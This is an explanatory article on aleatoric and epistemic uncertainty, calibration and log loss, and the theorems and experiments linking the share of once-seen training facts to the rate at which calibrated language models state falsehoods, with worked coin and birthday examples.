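# Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, and whether gaps and noise in training data make hallucination unavoidable

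## Two kinds of uncertainty, calibration and hallucination

Statisticians, engineers and machine-learning researchers commonly divide uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation in the outcome itself, and epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. The division matters for language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, because the text they learn from contains both randomness and gaps. Researchers disagree about whether either makes confident false statements by these models unavoidable.

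A coin toss and a stranger's birthday show the difference between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. A model might be asked whether the next toss of a fair coin will land heads or tails, and whether a stranger was born on 3 March or 14 October, given that one of the dates is right. With no other information, it should give each answer a probability of one half. A million more recorded tosses would not change the odds for the coin, but the stranger's birth certificate would settle the date.

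Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation in the outcome, and it remains even for someone who knows the outcome's true probabilities given the available inputs. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the learner's lack of knowledge, and more data or information could reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference by comparing a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who knows no Swahili may be as unsure of the word's meaning as of the toss, but can look the word up in a dictionary.

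Many questions involve both kinds of uncertainty. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) uses the example of a coin whose chance of heads nobody has measured. Tossing it repeatedly reduces the epistemic uncertainty slowly, because the typical error of the estimate shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of tosses. If the coin is fair, that error is about 0.05 after 100 tosses and 0.005 after 10,000. The aleatoric uncertainty doesn't shrink, because the next toss still has even odds of landing heads.

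The definition depends heavily on the phrase "given the available inputs", and some researchers hold that the two kinds of uncertainty have no fixed boundary.

### Where the terms come from

"Aleatoric" comes from the Latin word for dice, and "epistemic" means relating to knowledge. In 1975 the philosopher Ian Hacking described probability as "Janus-faced", after the Roman god with two faces. He called the faces "aleatoric" and "epistemological". Understanding Uncertainty's *Two faces of probability*, a page from a University of Cambridge programme on risk, illustrates them with a die. Before the throw, probability describes something unpredictable in the situation, but once the die has landed under a cup, it describes what the onlooker knows.

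Both kinds of uncertainty were present early in the history of probability. Hacking's chapter *Duality* (2006) dates the birth of probability to the decade around 1660, when the London merchant John Graunt drew statistical inferences from mortality records and Blaise Pascal applied probabilistic reasoning to the existence of God.

Engineers find the distinction useful for planning because further study can reduce only the epistemic part. According to *Classification of Aleatory Variability and Epistemic Uncertainty for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analyses*, earthquake specialists have used both concepts widely since the 1980s. Their definitions, which the National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty* quotes, match the ones above. Epistemic uncertainty comes from incomplete knowledge of a phenomenon, while aleatory uncertainty is the inherent variability of a random phenomenon. In *Aleatory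 or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) say that modellers should call an uncertainty epistemic if they see a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model.

The terms spread in deep learning, the branch of machine learning that trains large neural networks, after a handful of papers in 2016 and 2017. One of the most influential was *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* by Kendall and Gal (2017). They defined aleatoric uncertainty as noise inherent in the observations, such as sensor noise, and epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty about the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In their tests on street scenes, a network that labels each pixel showed high aleatoric uncertainty along object edges and for distant objects. Its epistemic uncertainty was high on visually unusual patches, including a footpath the network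 failed to recognise.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman divide epistemic uncertainty into two parts. Approximation uncertainty arises when a learner has too little data to find the best rule among those it can represent. Model uncertainty arises because the learner may be unable to represent the right rule at all. For large neural networks, which can represent almost any rule, they regard model uncertainty as nearly negligible, while approximation uncertainty tends to be high wherever data are sparse.

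### Four senses of indeterminacy in the data

People who call training data "noisy" or "indeterminate" may be describing any of four situations, each with a different remedy.

A coin toss has a random outcome. A learner can work out the probabilities very precisely from data on thousands of earlier tosses, but no record of the past determines the next result, so the uncertainty is aleatoric. Until the coin lands, the only correct answer to "how will it land?" is a probability.

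Some facts, such as a person's birthday, have a definite answer that is missing from the training data. The learner cannot derive the birthday, because no rule connects a person's name to a date of birth. This uncertainty is epistemic, and a single reliable document would remove it.

Conflicting or mistaken sources are another case. Suppose two registers list different dates for the same person because a clerk mistyped one of them. As with the absent fact, there is one true date, but here the data contain two. How to classify the uncertainty depends on what the learner has to predict. The variation between documents is aleatoric if the task is to predict which date the next document will print, but if the task is to name the true date, the uncertainty is epistemic, because the original certificate would resolve it. The sensor noise that Kendall and Gal describe is a similar case, because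 the distance to a wall has one true value and only the readings vary.

Finally, a question may have several readings. "What is the capital of Georgia?" has the answer Tbilisi for the country and Atlanta for the American state. A learner can know both facts and still be unsure which answer the questioner wants. More text about capitals will not help, because only the questioner knows which Georgia they mean. The learner has to ask or give both answers.

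Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe a simpler division, from earlier work by Hüllermeier and Brinker, between "conflict", where the evidence favours more than one answer, and "ignorance", where there is hardly any evidence for any answer. A fact missing from the training data is a case of ignorance. Random outcomes, contradictory sources and ambiguous questions can all appear as conflict, because each pairs similar inputs with different answers. A learner given only these pairs cannot determine which of the three causes produced them.

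### Measuring the two kinds in bits

The usual way to put numbers on the two kinds relies on entropy, the standard measure of how unpredictable an outcome is. For an outcome y with probabilities p(y), the entropy is

H = − Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

and the unit is the bit. Two equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0.

Suppose the learner is unsure which parameters w are right and has a probability distribution over them, given its training data D. For a new input x, its overall prediction is the average of the predictions that the different parameters would make. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, split the entropy of this averaged prediction in two:

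H[p(y | x, D)] = E[ H[p(y | x, w)] ] + I(y; w | x, D).

The term on the left is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the aleatoric part. The E stands for an average over the plausible parameters, so this term is the entropy that would remain, on average, if the learner knew the right parameters. The last term is the epistemic part. It is the mutual information between outcome and parameters, which measures how much the learner expects to learn about the parameters by seeing the outcome. It is zero when all plausible parameters give the same prediction, and it grows as their predictions diverge.

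A coin makes the arithmetic easy. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.9 or with probability 0.1, and the learner considers the two equally likely. (An example in *Optimal sequential decision making with probabilistic digital twins* (2021) has the same form: there are two coins, and nobody knows which one is in use.) The averaged probability of heads is ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.5, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. If the learner knew the bias, whichever it was, the entropy of a toss would be

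−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.469 bits.

This is the aleatoric part, and the remaining 0.531 bits are epistemic. For a coin that the learner knows to be fair, the total is again 1 bit, but all of it is aleatoric because there is nothing left to learn about the coin.

Suppose the learner now sees one toss of the coin with the unknown bias, and it comes up heads. The probability that the bias is 0.9 rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the predicted probability of heads on the next toss rises to 0.82. Total uncertainty falls to 0.680 bits. The toss removes more than half of the epistemic part and leaves the aleatoric part unchanged.

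| Situation | Total (bits) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin that the learner knows to be fair | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Coin with a 0.9 or 0.1 chance of heads, before any toss | 1 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| The same coin after one toss | 0.680 | 0.469 | 0.211 |
| Coin whose chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, all values equally likely | 1 | 0.721 | 0.279 |
| Stranger's birthday, two equally likely dates | 1 | 0 | 1 |

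Four of the five rows have the same total and the same prediction of one half. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that averaging over the possibilities gives one half for both the fair coin and the coin of wholly unknown bias, so the final probability no longer shows whether the learner knows the coin well or knows nothing about it. In the fourth row, a learner with no idea of the bias gets only a fairly small epistemic score, because most of the possible biases would leave the toss quite unpredictable even to someone who knew the bias.

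Separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty requires a distribution over parameters, but an ordinary neural network has only one set of parameters. A common substitute is an ensemble, a group of networks trained separately on the same task. The average entropy of the networks' individual predictions estimates the aleatoric part. The entropy of their pooled prediction is higher when the networks disagree, and the difference estimates the epistemic part. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes this decomposition as standard in several areas, including active learning, in which a system chooses which examples to learn from next.

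An experiment by Depeweg and colleagues shows why active learning needs this decomposition. They trained a network on a toy problem with one input, using 750 points clustered around three input values, with noise that varied with the input. Epistemic uncertainty was highest in the sparse regions between the clusters, where new data would help most. Total uncertainty did not identify those regions. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026) notes that there is no tractable way to estimate the mutual information at the scale of language models, and uses a substitute based on variance. Even where researchers can compute the decomposition, it reflects the learner's own beliefs. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith and colleagues, 2025) points out that with limited data the "aleatoric" term is only an estimate of the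 uncertainty that would remain with unlimited data, and that this estimate can be far off.

### Bayes error, log loss and calibration

Entropy measures the uncertainty in a prediction before the outcome is known. Judging the learner afterwards requires a scoring rule, and the choice of rule affects which behavior it rewards.

The simplest scoring rule counts mistakes: the learner names one outcome and scores 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong. The learner does best by always naming the most probable outcome. The error rate that remains is the Bayes error, the lowest rate possible for a learner that must name one outcome and knows the true probabilities. For an input x, it equals one minus the probability of the most probable outcome. The Bayes error is 50% for a fair coin and 10% for a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. For the stranger's birthday it is zero, since the true probability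 of the right date is 1.

Bayes error therefore reflects only aleatoric uncertainty, and epistemic uncertainty adds further mistakes. With the coin whose bias is 0.9 or 0.1, a learner that has seen no tosses will be wrong half the time. After one toss, it can predict the side that came up and be wrong only 18% of the time. With more tosses, its error rate approaches the Bayes error of 10%.

Log loss scores the probabilities a learner gives to the possible outcomes, instead of a single answer. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred: 1 bit for a probability of 0.5, 6.6 bits for 0.01, and infinite for zero. For the coin that lands heads nine times in ten, reporting a 0.9 probability of heads gives an average loss of 0.469 bits per toss, compared with 1 bit for reporting 0.5 and 0.677 bits for reporting 0.99. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in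 *Machine Learning*, explain that when there are two possible outcomes, the prediction that minimises this loss is the true probability given the input. The lowest reachable average is the entropy of the outcome, which for this coin is the 0.469 bits given above as the aleatoric part. Counting mistakes gives a learner no incentive to report the true probability, because learners that report 0.9 and 0.99 both predict heads and are wrong on a tenth of the tosses.

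Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. The statistician Philip Dawid gave the standard illustration in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982). Take a weather forecaster's record over a long period and pick out all the days on which the forecast gave a 30% chance of rain. If it rained on about 30% of those days, and the same match holds for every other percentage, the forecaster is well calibrated. In symbols, for every stated probability q,

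P(event happens | stated probability is q) = q.

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without knowing much. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated. So is someone who forecasts 100% before every wet day and 0% before every dry one, but only this second forecaster has discrimination, the ability of confidence scores to separate right answers from wrong ones. Several theorems address how far a learner can achieve calibration in practice, and with what trade-offs.

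Calibration also depends on which cases are counted. Duarte and colleagues give an example from particle physics, where researchers often train a classifier on equal numbers of "signal" and "background" events, although signal may be very rare in the real experiment. A classifier calibrated on the training mixture is no longer calibrated when the proportions change. Likewise, a language model may be calibrated over a whole test but badly miscalibrated on questions about obscure people.

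Calibration also doesn't separate the two kinds of uncertainty. A model that gives a probability of one half to heads and one half to 3 March is calibrated on both kinds of question, provided the first-named date is right about half the time over many such strangers. The source of the uncertainty may not matter either when the model has to pick an answer. The National Academies' panel remarks that a rational person would accept the same bet before a coin flip and after it, while the coin is still covered. Hüllermeier and Waegeman observe that the source starts to matter once the learner can decline to answer or look for more information.

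### Training a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To produce text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. Training has two stages. In pretraining, the developer runs the model on a very large body of text and adjusts its parameters to lower the log loss on each next token. This produces a base model, which continues text in the manner of its sources. In post-training, the developer turns the base model into an assistant, typically by training it on example answers and then by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. The reward may come from people's ratings or from an automatic check. Grünefeld and colleagues note that in training models that write out long chains of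 reasoning, the reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, not on whether the steps are valid.

Pretraining and post-training therefore affect a model's probabilities differently. Log loss in pretraining favours probabilities that match frequencies in the training text, even when the text is wrong. If most documents repeat the same wrong date, the best prediction of the next token is that date. In post-training, the effect depends on the reward. Giving one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else works like counting mistakes, and a guess then always scores at least as well as admitting ignorance.

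### Hallucination and confident error

A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. Researchers who prove theorems about hallucination usually count every false output as one, whatever probability the model gave it. A confident error is a false answer given with more confidence, stated or implied, than its real chance of being right warrants. Hallucinations and confident errors often coincide, but either can occur without the other.

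Suppose a model is asked for the birthdays of 100 strangers, each with two possible dates, and gives each date a probability of one half. If it picks a date at random for each stranger and writes a flat statement such as "She was born on 3 March", about 50 of the 100 statements will be false. These false statements are both hallucinations and confident errors, because a flat statement implies near certainty and each had only a one-half chance of being right. The model's probabilities were perfectly calibrated, but the program that turned them into sentences left them out, which made the statements overconfident.

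Suppose the model instead writes, "It was either 3 March or 14 October; if I had to guess, 3 March." Its guess is wrong just as often, but the reader knows it is a guess, and none of the 50 wrong guesses is a confident error. If we check only the guessed date, we still count 50 false outputs.

A model can also hallucinate when its confidence is fully justified. Suppose it copies birthdays from a register that is right 99 times in 100, and says it is 99% sure of each. About one statement in 100 will be false and will count as a hallucination under the theorems, even though the evidence justified the model's confidence. Conversely, a model that says "I am 90% sure it was 3 March" when its real chance of being right is one half has hedged, so it has not presented the date as plain fact, but if the date is wrong, the answer is still a confident error.

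A proof that a model must produce false outputs at a certain rate therefore does not establish how many of those outputs are confident errors. That also depends on whether the model's internal probabilities match its actual chances of being right, and whether its wording reflects those probabilities.

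## The view that calibrated models must state falsehoods

The best-known proof that language models must produce false outputs is in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024). It proves that a calibrated base model makes false statements at a rate close to the share of training facts that appear exactly once. Adam Kalai, then at Microsoft Research, and Santosh Vempala, then at the Georgia Institute of Technology, released a preprint in 2023 and presented the theorem in 2024 at STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science.

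The theorem assumes conditions that favour the model. The training documents contain no errors, each states at most one fact, and the world doesn't change. The model writes its own documents rather than answering users, whose questions could mislead it. Real training text also contains mistakes that a model can repeat, but the source of falsehoods described in the theorem would remain even if every training document were correct.

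### Arbitrary facts and the missing mass

The theorem is about arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts. Kalai and Vempala's example is a sentence reporting that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. Text about other people's lunches would not establish it. An inequality such as 572 < 120523 is not arbitrary, because a model can learn the rule for comparing numbers and apply it to pairs that never appeared in training.

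The missing mass is the probability that the next fact from the same source as the training data never appeared in that data. How often unknown arbitrary facts come up for a model depends on this probability. It cannot be observed directly, but the singleton rate, the share of training items that appear exactly once, is a good estimate of it. This method is called Good-Turing estimation, after Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1953.

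If we remove one fact from a collection of n, the other n − 1 will contain no copy of it only if it appeared once. When we do this for each fact in turn, the share with no remaining copy is therefore the singleton rate. Each check imitates drawing one new fact after seeing n − 1 others, which is why the singleton rate estimates the missing mass.

Suppose a collection contains a million mentions of people's birthdays, and 200,000 concern people whose birthdays appear nowhere else in the collection. The singleton rate is 0.20, so about a fifth of future mentions should concern birthdays the collection lacks. With the error margin Kalai and Vempala use, an estimate from a million mentions is within about 0.006 of the true share (the missing mass) with 95% confidence, whatever the distribution of facts.

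### Calibration for a model that writes

Kalai and Vempala needed a different definition of calibration from the one used for weather forecasts, because a forecaster only predicts events, while a language model produces some of the statements to which it assigns probabilities. They applied their definition to whole statements because any fact can be worded in many ways. They point out that old trigram models, which predict each word from the previous two, are naturally calibrated word by word but still write mostly gibberish.

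Let p(y) be the probability that a document from the source of the training text makes the statement y, and let g(y) be the probability that a document written by the model makes it. False statements have p(y) = 0, since the text contains no errors. The model is calibrated if, for every statement y,

g(y) = the average of p(y′) over all statements y′ that the model rates equally, g(y′) = g(y).

Statements with different true frequencies can therefore receive the same probability from the model, as long as that probability is right on average. Miscalibration is half the sum, over all statements, of the absolute difference between g(y) and this average. (For the theorem, Kalai and Vempala also allow averages over statements that the model rates nearly equally.)

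An example shows what the definition permits. Of four plausible statements, A, B and C are true and D is false, but only A and B appeared in the training data.

| Statement | Frequency in the source text | Calibrated model | Model that only repeats its training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (true, in the training data) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| B (true, in the training data) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| C (true, absent) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
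| D (false) | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Hallucination rate | | 0.1 | 0 |
| Miscalibration | | 0 | 0.2 |

Nothing in the training data distinguishes C from D, so the calibrated model assigns each a probability of 0.1, the average of their frequencies. One in ten of the documents it generates therefore contains a falsehood. The model that only repeats its training data never generates falsehoods, but its miscalibration equals the missing mass.

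The calibrated model hallucinates more often when there are more false statements. If there were 999 false statements like D, it would assign a probability of 0.0002 to each of the 1,000 unseen statements, and its hallucination rate would rise to 0.1998, almost the whole missing mass of 0.2.

### The bound and its proof

This example extends to a general theorem under two assumptions. The first is that true statements are rare among plausible ones, with at most ρ true statements for every false one, where ρ is small (Kalai and Vempala write it as e⁻ˢ). The second, called regularity, is that once the training data are fixed, every unseen statement has the same chance of being true and the same expected frequency in the source text.

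With n training documents, the following bound then holds with probability at least 1 − δ, for any learning algorithm:

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 3ρ/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ) / n).

At 99% confidence, δ is 0.01 and the last two terms become 300ρ and about 6.2/√n. With a million training documents and one true statement per million false ones, they add up to less than 0.007. If the singleton rate were 0.20, a perfectly calibrated model would then hallucinate in at least 19% of the documents it generates.

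The proof begins with the probability the model gives to unseen statements. The total probability of these statements in the source text is the missing mass, and a calibrated model must give them roughly the same total. It can give them slightly less, because averaging may shift some probability from unseen statements to seen ones that the model considers equally likely. But unseen statements vastly outnumber seen ones, so this loss is at most ρ on average.

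The next step shows that nearly all of this probability falls on false statements. By regularity, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true given the training data, with a chance of at most about ρ. Because the model learns only from those data, the expected share of this probability that falls on true statements has the same bound, whether the model spreads it evenly over the unseen statements or puts it all on a few. A larger network or a better training method would not help, because the data contain no pattern that separates the true unseen statements from the false ones. Good-Turing estimation then replaces the unobservable missing mass with the singleton rate.

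Kalai and Vempala also showed that their lower bound on the hallucination rate cannot be raised much. They described an algorithm that repeats memorised training facts, except that with probability equal to the singleton rate it outputs a random unseen statement. The algorithm would be useless as a language model, but it is almost perfectly calibrated and its hallucination rate never exceeds the singleton rate, so calibration alone does not force a higher rate.

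Regularity is the hardest assumption to satisfy. One fact often rules out another or makes it more likely. For example, a person who ate lunch in one restaurant did not eat the same lunch in another, and some people order the same dish every day. Kalai and Vempala have a weaker version of the theorem that allows some dependence but subtracts a larger amount. They acknowledge that this amount becomes too large for the theorem to be useful if many people have predictable habits, and that a model could then learn the habits and hallucinate less.

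The 2024 bound is also weak for birthdays. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so ρ is about 1/364 and the term 300ρ is about 0.82. At 99% confidence, the bound is therefore uninformative unless the singleton rate exceeds 0.82. Later work by Kalai, Vempala and others removed this weakness.

### From writing statements to judging them

*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a September 2025 preprint by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, derives hallucination from the simpler task of deciding whether a given output is valid. The version published in *Nature* in April 2026, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, uses the same reduction. Any language model can be used as a classifier by accepting the outputs to which it assigns a high enough probability.

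Divide all plausible outputs into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and let |V| and |E| be the sizes of the sets. The classifier faces a test in which half the items are valid outputs, drawn with the frequencies of the training text, and half are errors picked uniformly at random. It accepts an output if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Then

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − miscalibration.

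"Error rate" is how often the model generates invalid outputs. Miscalibration, now defined more narrowly than before, is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the outputs the classifier accepts and their total probability in the training text.

The classifier can make two kinds of mistake, and each implies errors in the model's writing. If the classifier accepts an error as valid, the model produces that error with a probability above 1/|E|. The same error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the classifier's.

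Suppose the valid outputs that the classifier rejects make up a share m of the training text, and so m/2 of the test. A calibrated model also gives a total probability of m to all the outputs that the classifier rejects. Each of these has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the valid ones together have at most |V|/|E|. The model must therefore give the rest, at least m − |V|/|E|, to errors.

A single birthday missing from the training data can be used to check the bound. Suppose the model knows nothing about the date and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. These probabilities are all below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date. It misclassifies all the valid items in the test and none of the errors, so its misclassification rate is one half. There are two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the bound on the error rate is 2 × ½ − 2/364,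 or 99.5%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

The reduction also covers errors that are not caused by missing facts. In one of the authors' examples, a trigram model must complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind". The model predicts each word from only the previous two, which are "out of" in both cases, so it errs at least half the time when the two sentences are equally common. More training text would not fix this, because the model cannot represent the right rule. Hüllermeier and Waegeman call this model uncertainty.

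### Why log loss pushes miscalibration towards zero

The bound would have little force if ordinary training produced badly miscalibrated models. Kalai and colleagues give a short argument that it doesn't. Suppose a model places a total probability of 0.6 on the outputs above the threshold, but these outputs make up 0.7 of the text. Multiply the probabilities of all these outputs by a factor s and rescale everything so that the total is 1 again. At s = 1, the slope of the log loss (in natural logarithms) is the model's total minus the text's total:

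0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1.

The slope is negative, so raising s slightly would lower the loss. The loss reaches its minimum at s ≈ 1.56, where the outputs above the threshold have a total probability of 0.7, as in the text. The size of the slope at s = 1 equals the miscalibration term in the bound. A model that can make this adjustment therefore cannot be at a minimum of the loss while it is miscalibrated in this sense.

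The argument applies to the loss on new text from the same source, not the loss on the training sample. A model that only recited its training documents would score well on them and never hallucinate, but its log loss would be infinite on any new document that contained anything else. Developers want a base model that predicts new text, so they try to avoid producing such a model.

Some direct evidence suggests that base models are calibrated. Both papers cite OpenAI's data on GPT-4, a 2023 model. Its stated probabilities on a multiple-choice test matched its accuracy well after pretraining and less well after reinforcement learning. Kalai and Vempala caution that this is calibration on exam answers, whereas their theorem concerns calibration over generated statements, which is intractable to measure for many models.

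### The bound for birthdays

The preprint applies the reduction to arbitrary facts in the form of questions and answers. The right answer to each question is random and independent of the other answers, and the training text sometimes answers a question and sometimes says "I don't know". The singleton rate is the number of questions that the text answers exactly once, divided by the number N of training items. With 99% probability, any learning algorithm then produces a model for which

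error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − miscalibration,

where |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question.

The proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* contains the same constants. The 2 is the number of valid responses to each question, and the 35 is 6 ln 300, about 34.2, rounded up. The proof relies on the training data containing no information about the unanswered birthdays. One can therefore treat those dates as if they were drawn after training ended, and a classifier fixed before the draw will on average be wrong about them half the time.

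Take a singleton rate of 0.20, 364 wrong dates per person and 100 million training items. The term 2/364 is 0.0055. The natural logarithm of 100 million is 18.42, so the sampling term is (35 + 110.5)/10,000 = 0.0146. This leaves

0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0146 ≈ 0.18

before subtracting miscalibration. A perfectly calibrated model would answer at least 18% of such questions with a wrong date. The result depends heavily on the amount of data:

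| Training items | Sampling term | Lower bound on the error rate, before miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.329 | below zero |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 0.077 |
| 10 million | 0.042 | 0.153 |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 0.180 |
| 1 billion | 0.005 | 0.189 |

At 100,000 items, the sum is −0.135, and the bound gives no information because an error rate can't be negative. The bound becomes positive only at about 330,000 items. With a small sample, the sampling term, which allows for bad luck in the draw of the training data, is larger than the singleton rate. The negative bound therefore doesn't mean that models trained on less data make fewer errors.

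The theorem also shows that, with 99% probability, some calibrated model has an error rate of at most about 20.1% in the 100-million-item case. That model memorises every answer in the training data. For an unknown birthday, it outputs "I don't know" as often as that answer appears for that person in the training text, and otherwise picks a date at random. The lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve is therefore between about 18% and 20%. Kalai and colleagues round this in their main text to "at least 20% of birthday facts".

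These percentages apply when people ask each question as often as it appears in the training text. People who ask mostly about celebrities would get fewer wrong dates, and people who ask about their neighbours would get more. The singleton rate of 0.20 is an illustration, not a measurement of real text.

### Tests with controlled singleton rates

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by building training sets whose singleton rate they could control. They started with bigram models, which choose each item in a sequence based only on the one before it. Each fact was a list of six items from the film database IMDb (actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year). Each model trained on 10,000 lists and then generated 10,000 of its own.

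As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false lists rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%. Under the theorem, a miscalibrated model can have a hallucination rate below the singleton rate, and miscalibration rose with the singleton rate in these runs. Some of the errors probably come from the bigram model's short memory, which lets it attach one film's director to another film's cast. Miao and Kearns report that models with longer memories hallucinated less but showed the same overall pattern.

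They also deliberately raised miscalibration while holding the singleton rate fixed. They added an extra count to each pair of neighbouring entries in a small set of training lists, which made the model overconfident about those lists. The training sets in these runs held 5,000 lists, and in some cases treating 312 of them, about 6%, halved the hallucination rate. When they treated all the lists, the effect disappeared because the extra counts cancelled out.

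Miao and Kearns next fine-tuned (further trained) four small neural language models, two from Google's T5 family and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-2, on invented biographies with seven attributes, such as birth date, college and employer. The singleton rates ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%, and the models hallucinated less at lower rates. At a singleton rate of 27.65%, the smallest T5 model hallucinated about 40% less after they repeated 5% of the examples ten times in the last stage of training. But its accuracy when asked for particular attributes stayed at about the level it had reached before the repetition, whereas it would have kept improving with ordinary training.

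The GPT-2 results weaken the case for repetition as a general remedy. Repeating examples late in training increased hallucination in both GPT-2 models, while repeating them early reduced it by 8–10%. In the T5 models, early repetition made no difference to the final hallucination rate. Repeating examples both early and late did not help in any of the four models. The experiments therefore support the link between singletons and hallucination, but show that raising miscalibration lowers hallucination only in some models and at some stages of training. This is consistent with the theorem, which gives a minimum hallucination rate that a miscalibrated model can exceed. The journal version, from February 2026, lists Kalai and Vempala as its reviewers.

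### Unseen truths and scientific discovery

The theorem implies that almost all the probability a model gives to unseen statements goes to false ones. This is too pessimistic for scientific research, where every discovery is a true statement that was absent from the data. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem to regularity, the assumption that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. If that assumption holds and few unseen statements are true, no learning algorithm can make discoveries at an appreciable rate.

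They replace that assumption with a "frontier" of candidate statements, such as plausible chemical formulas, whose chance of being true given the data lies between α and β. The remaining unseen statements are as unlikely to be true as before. For every hallucination on the frontier, a model should produce, on average, between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β) discoveries. That means one discovery per hallucination if every candidate has an even chance of being true, and one for every nine hallucinations if the chance is one in ten. The singleton rate appears in both their upper and lower limits on discovery because it estimates how much probability a calibrated model places on unseen statements of any kind.

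Uzunoglu and colleagues tested two open-weight models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's gemma-3-12b-it. One task was to propose the formula of a material with given properties, and the test materials had entered a public database after the models' knowledge cutoffs. The researchers counted a training example as a singleton if no other example combined the same chemical elements. As the singleton rate went from 0 to 1, the share of test materials that gpt-oss-20b found within 16 attempts rose from 21.3% to 27.8%. The models also made more discoveries in a genomics task, where they had to propose an edit to a DNA sequence.

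A more varied training set might have explained the improvement, so the researchers ran another test in which every training set contained the same 5,000 combinations of elements. Discoveries still increased with the singleton rate. When they tested gpt-oss-20b on unseen materials from the same version of the database as its training data, discoveries and hallucinations rose together. This trend disappeared when they trained the model for three or five passes over the data instead of one. The extra passes increased miscalibration most at high singleton rates.

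In these experiments, a singleton is a rare group of materials, which is a looser definition than a fact stated once. The theoretical point is stronger than the numerical fit. How much of the missing mass leads to false statements depends on how well the known facts predict the unknown ones. Known materials narrow the possibilities for unknown ones considerably, whereas known birthdays are almost no help in predicting others.

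### Which facts the bound covers

The theorems are about epistemic uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues use the word "epistemic" for facts such as a missing birthday. In their training text, the only randomness in the answers is the choice between answering and abstaining. They mention aleatoric uncertainty only when discussing ambiguous questions, which their definition of an error excludes. The theorems therefore show that gaps in the data force a calibrated model to produce false outputs, but they don't show what effect noise has.

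The bound does not imply errors on facts that the training text repeats. Most country capitals appear many times, so their singleton rate is near zero and so is the bound. Kalai and colleagues observe that language models rarely get capitals wrong. The bound also does not imply errors on facts that follow a rule, because a learner can work them out without having seen them.

Missing knowledge is only one cause of hallucination, and probably a minor one for invented references to books and articles. A published work usually appears in several places, such as the author's web page, library catalogues and other works' bibliographies, so the singleton rate for references should be low. Yet invented references are among the most notorious hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala concluded that these must have another cause, possibly a network's limited capacity to store a great many facts at once. The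 *Nature* article likewise suggests that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database built from the same text.

Kalai and Vempala give two reasons to think that many facts appear only once in training data, despite the size of the web. Developers remove duplicates, and in many natural distributions a constant share of items appears exactly once however large the sample grows. Minutes of local meetings, for example, contain many details that nobody repeats. The argument is plausible, but Kalai and Vempala assume, rather than measure, that half of posts about lunches are unique. Without a measured singleton rate, the theorem shows how hallucination depends on that rate but doesn't give an actual hallucination rate for any deployed model.

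### Calibrated probabilities and flat assertions

The theorems count false statements, not confident errors, but a calibrated base model will produce both. If a person's birthday is missing from the training data, the model ideally gives each date a probability of 1/365. An unhedged sentence sampled from those probabilities, such as "She was born on 7 March", will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

The preprint opens with an example in which the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although the birthday is in autumn. Each reply looked like a statement of fact, and a user could have told that the model was guessing only by comparing all three. DeepSeek-V3 had been through post-training, so the example illustrates the behaviour but doesn't test the theorem,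 which is about calibrated models.

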